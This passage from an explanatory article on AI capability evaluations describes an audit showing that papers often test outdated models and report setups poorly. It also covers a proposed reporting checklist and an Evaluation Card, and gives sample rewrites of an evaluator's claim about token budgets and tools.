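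They also found that researchers tend to test models well behind the best available. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of ability. That is larger than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The 10.45 figure relies on estimated evaluation dates for most papers. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may choose newer models, or the estimated dates may be too late, which would exaggerate the gap.

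The audit has other limits. A language model extracted the details from the papers, and Gringras and Salahshoor could not check that many by hand. They also estimate that their search found only about 60 per cent of the relevant papers in two large topic areas. The findings are good evidence of poor reporting, but they don't show that any particular model would have done better in another set-up, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out.

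In one illustration, they multiply the estimated effects of an older model, missing tools, a weaker scaffold and other shortcomings to get about 12 per cent of the best available performance. They acknowledge that the effects may not be independent and that some comparisons also change the model, so this result needs particular care. The scaffold comparison, for instance, switches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it can't show how much a better scaffold would help either model.

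As a remedy, they propose a 13-item checklist that covers details such as the model version, date, reasoning mode, tools and scaffold. An extension claim should also state the token budget. Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators document and justify the assumptions that connect a score to an ability. The hypothetical evaluator could use it to note that five runs on the same task may all fail for the same reason.

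### Rewriting the evaluator's sentence

The hypothetical evaluator wrote that the model "could solve more with a larger budget or better tools". After the sweep, the evaluator could replace the part about the budget with a result:

*With up to 50 million tokens per run and the same scaffold, the model passed at least one run on 5 of the 30 tasks it had never passed within 2 million tokens. It passed one of those five only once in five runs.*

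An evaluator who has only the original 200 runs has to say less about what the model could do, but can be much clearer about what it did:

*With up to 2 million tokens per run and a scaffold with a command line, a file viewer and compaction, the model passed 40 of 200 runs, all on the same 10 of the 40 tasks. It failed all five runs on each of the other 30. On one of those tasks it ran out of tokens halfway through a correct repair, and on another the viewer hid the faulty line, so we suggest testing a larger budget and a better viewer separately. We have tested neither, and we do not know whether either would let the model solve any more tasks.*
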